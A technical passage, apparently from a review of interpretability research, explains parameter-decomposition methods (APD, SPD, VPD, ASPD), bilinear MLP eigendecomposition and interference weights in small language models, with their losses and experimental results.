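Braun and colleagues chose pieces by how few of them the network needs on any one input. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the network's weights as one long vector θ and splits it into components P₁ to P_C. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L_faithful = ‖θ − (P₁ + … + P_C)‖² / N

L_minimal = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ))

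L_simple = Σ |λ|ᵖ

The first loss trains the components to add up to the original N weights. In the second, f is the network's output on input x, and κ is the sum of the k components with the largest estimated effect on that output. D measures how far the output changes when κ replaces the original weights, so this loss trains a few components to reproduce the whole network's output on x.

The third loss favours low rank by adding up the singular values λ of the active components, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. For example, singular values of 3 and 4 have the same sum of squares as a single value of 5, but with p = ½ they add 3.7 to the loss instead of 2.2.

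Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks like the one above, one with 5 features in 2 dimensions and another with 40 features in 10. APD found the features' directions almost exactly, with cosine similarities of at least 0.996, but its vectors were about 11% too short in the first network and 6% too short in the second. Each component also takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model.

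#### Random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each matrix separately into rank-one pieces, and it can use more pieces than the matrix's rank:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

For each piece, a small extra network predicts its causal importance g on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). Training then multiplies the piece by a mask:

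m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays whole, one with g = 0.8 keeps between 80% and 100% of its size, and one with g = 0 can take any size from nothing to full. If W′ stands for the masked weights, the total loss is:

L = L_faithful + β₁ D(f(x; W′), f(x; W)) + β₂ L_layer + β₃ Σ gᵖ

The second term keeps the masked network's output close to the original. L_layer does the same with only one layer masked at a time. The last term pushes the importances towards zero, and the β values set the balance between the terms.

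Random masks help detect pieces that cancel each other. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to an output. Deleting both changes nothing, so a method that deletes all the supposedly unimportant pieces together could overlook them. If random masks keep 80% of the first and 30% of the second, the output changes by 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so SPD has to mark the pieces as important.

On the same two toy networks, SPD matched the directions to three decimal places and the lengths to within about 1%. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a 2 by 2 identity matrix into the smaller network, SPD used only two of the 20 available pieces for it. Methods that only reward having few active features can keep splitting such a matrix into narrower pieces.

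#### Output matrices

Another toy network had to compute 100 functions with only 50 hidden units. SPD split its input matrix into 100 pieces, one for each function, whereas an SVD could give at most 50. In the output matrix, SPD found 50 pieces, but the network needed all of them on almost any input, so they amounted to a single block of rank 50. APD had previously split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of the hyperparameter k.

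If the output matrices of real MLP layers behave like this, the method can't explain how the layer's separate results get back into the residual stream. In the method's defence, the network may apply the same linear map to its hidden units whatever the input, in which case splitting the map would invent distinctions that aren't in the network. Writing each result back separately would also add a lot of interference, so training may be unlikely to produce separate pieces.

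The toy experiment also shows that the components found depend on the penalty. When Bushnaq and colleagues set β₃ too high, the output matrix split into roughly one piece per function and the masked network became less accurate. Finding separate pieces in an output matrix is therefore weak evidence that the network uses them separately.

### From toy models to language models

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers. They first decomposed a very simple model, a two-layer transformer without MLP layers that had learned to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the token after it. SPD matched the model's predictions with fewer components than a greedy SVD truncation needed.

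They then applied SPD to GPT-2 Small on two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Only 96 pieces were active. In the first MLP layer, two pieces were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original model made his sport much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

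This is causal evidence about MLP components, which the earlier studies of singular vectors mostly lacked. But a decomposition fitted to two sentences only has to separate those two, so it can't show whether the Bryant pieces also have other functions on ordinary text.

#### A whole model on ordinary text

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a complete language model using general text. The model is smaller than GPT-2 Small, with four blocks and 67 million parameters. The paper's new method, VPD, adds two main terms to the loss. One uses masks optimised to do as much damage as possible within the range that the importances allow.

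The other penalises each use of a piece more heavily the more often the piece is active, which favours splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs. For example, if importances are all 0 or 1, the penalty for one piece active on 200 tokens is 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, while the total for two pieces active on 100 tokens each is about 1,330.

VPD started with 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. About 10,000 stayed in use, and each token needed 205 on average. When the model ran with only the pieces marked as needed for each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 (perplexity from 15.0 to 18.9). The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

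Some of the pieces marked as unimportant were not safe to remove. When masks were optimised to cause damage, the KL divergence from the original predictions reached 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. A divergence of 25 leaves almost nothing of the original predictions, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition doesn't need to withstand every possible attack.

The SVD would give these 24 matrices up to 18,432 components, so VPD used fewer, though it could have used more. In the second block, VPD used only 15 components for the query matrix and about 460 across the two MLP matrices, while the SVD would give each matrix up to 768. On this model, VPD therefore differed from the SVD mainly in how it chose its components. The result is also consistent with there being a useful low-rank substitute that truncation by singular value misses. However, the rise in loss comes from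 changing all four blocks at once, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the second block.

The toy result about output matrices doesn't carry over directly to this model. If one of its MLP output matrices worked as a single full-rank block, every token would need 768 pieces from that matrix alone, but tokens needed only 205 from all 24 matrices combined. However, the sparsity penalty may have forced some of the splitting.

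Bushnaq and colleagues mainly compared VPD with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output using a few active features. With standard training, VPD predicted text better for the same number of active parts, but it had no clear lead when both methods had the same training objective. VPD did avoid splitting features. When the number of available parts increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their available features.

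#### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on larger models and proposed an alternative, ASPD. ASPD learns sparse features of the residual stream and pairs each one with a rank-one piece of a weight matrix, which is used only when that feature is active. The active pieces are trained to reproduce the matrix's output, so gradients don't have to pass back through the rest of the model.

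Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models. They measured how interpretable the components were by giving a language model four texts that activated a component and one that didn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small, MLP input | Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | Qwen-3-8B, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
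| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with a loss on the matrix's own output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VPD was close to chance on both larger models, and ignoring pieces with low importance didn't help. ASPD also allowed more precise edits. Cao and colleagues deleted the pieces most closely linked to a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to others. In Qwen, deleting ASPD's pieces was 6.7 times as selective as deleting random pieces, while deleting VPD's was slightly less selective than random.

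The comparison may be unfair to VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues designed to decompose all of a model's matrices together. ASPD also drops the requirement that the pieces add up to the original matrix. Its pieces approximate what the matrix does on typical text and may miss other behaviour. Because the experiment fixed an average of 32 active pieces per token, ASPD had to split Gemma's output matrix whether or not the model uses it in separate parts.

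Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. In one MLP layer, an input piece that responded to names such as NBC and Fox connected strongly to an output piece associated with news generally. Their tests did not include the SVD. Comparing these pieces with singular components of the same matrix would be more useful for choosing between the methods.

### MLP layers without the elementwise nonlinearity

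An ordinary MLP layer has no single SVD because of its nonlinear step. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a layer that can be decomposed as a whole. It is a gated layer without the Swish function:

MLP(x) = D · ((G · x) ⊙ (U · x))

Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, so the layer's output depends only on products of pairs of inputs. A third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers, can therefore describe the layer exactly, with one entry for each output and each pair of inputs.

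To analyse the layer, Pearce and colleagues choose a direction in its output, such as the one that represents a token or a feature. The tensor then reduces to a symmetric matrix Q, and the output along that direction is:

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

The vectors v are the perpendicular eigenvectors of Q, and each eigenvalue λ gives the strength and sign of its vector's contribution. Truncation keeps the terms whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero.

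For example, an output equal to x₁x₂ has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, which give:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the output is 1. So two eigenvectors can detect when both inputs are present together, which a linear map can't do.

Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature activates when a word such as "not" occurs together with features that favour negative words, and it shifts the prediction towards positive words such as "good". Two eigenvalues of its matrix Q, 0.62 and −0.66, are much further from zero than the rest. An approximation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 when the feature was active.

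They selected this example because it was clear, but two eigenvectors were also enough for a correlation above 0.75 on most features, counting only inputs where the feature was active. The correlation depended heavily on the quality of the sparse autoencoders that produced the features. In one test, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59.

The most severe truncation was on a much easier task, classifying handwritten digits. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, used a model with one bilinear layer and a width of 300. They kept only about 3% of the eigenvectors, 10 for each digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%.

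Bilinear layers only partly avoid the limits of the SVD. Each output direction has its own eigenvectors, so a layer can have more eigenvectors than dimensions. But the eigenvectors for any one output direction are still perpendicular and may mix overlapping features. In the digit classifier, for example, one eigenvector for the digit 1 responded to strokes at two different slants.

Developers normally have to choose bilinear MLPs before training. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing them as imposing a structure on the model. Bilinear layers also predict text slightly less well than SwiGLU. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg fine-tuned an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, into a bilinear version using little data, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so an analysis of the new version may not describe the original.

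### Which connections help the model?

Even when the right features are known, the weights between them are hard to interpret. In the three-feature example, the overlap between A and B creates a connection of −6 that serves no purpose. ReLU removes its effect when A occurs alone, but when A and B occur together, the connection lowers A's reading from 10 to 4. Connections like this, which are useless or harmful side effects of superposition, are called interference weights.

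In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, then multiplied the model's matrices to get about 331 million direct connections, or virtual weights, between tokens, positions, features and predictions.

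They measured each connection in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the connection is removed, so a harmful connection has a negative value. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = average over texts of ½ · Varₚ(a)

Here a is the vector of the connection's contributions to the tokens' scores. Varₚ is the probability-weighted variance that Weilun Xu used to rank unembedding directions, so contributions to low-probability tokens have little effect on it.

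In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so that connection can only make predictions worse. It was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, and both are common after "IN" in capitalised text.

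Across the model, helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Size was sometimes a good guide, as the largest connections from a feature for Chinese text were useful. Effectiveness was a better one. The most effective connections were all helpful, while those of middling effectiveness included both helpful and harmful ones.

Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same number of connections chosen by size raised the loss much more. The remaining 15% still amount to about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues estimated from a random sample that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% provide 99%.

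They conclude that a better measure of importance wouldn't make the model much simpler, and that finding a different set of features is more promising. Their measurements also take too much compute for large models. Engineers can't use the measurements directly for compression, because each virtual weight is a product of several matrices, and no edit to the original parameters removes just one virtual weight.
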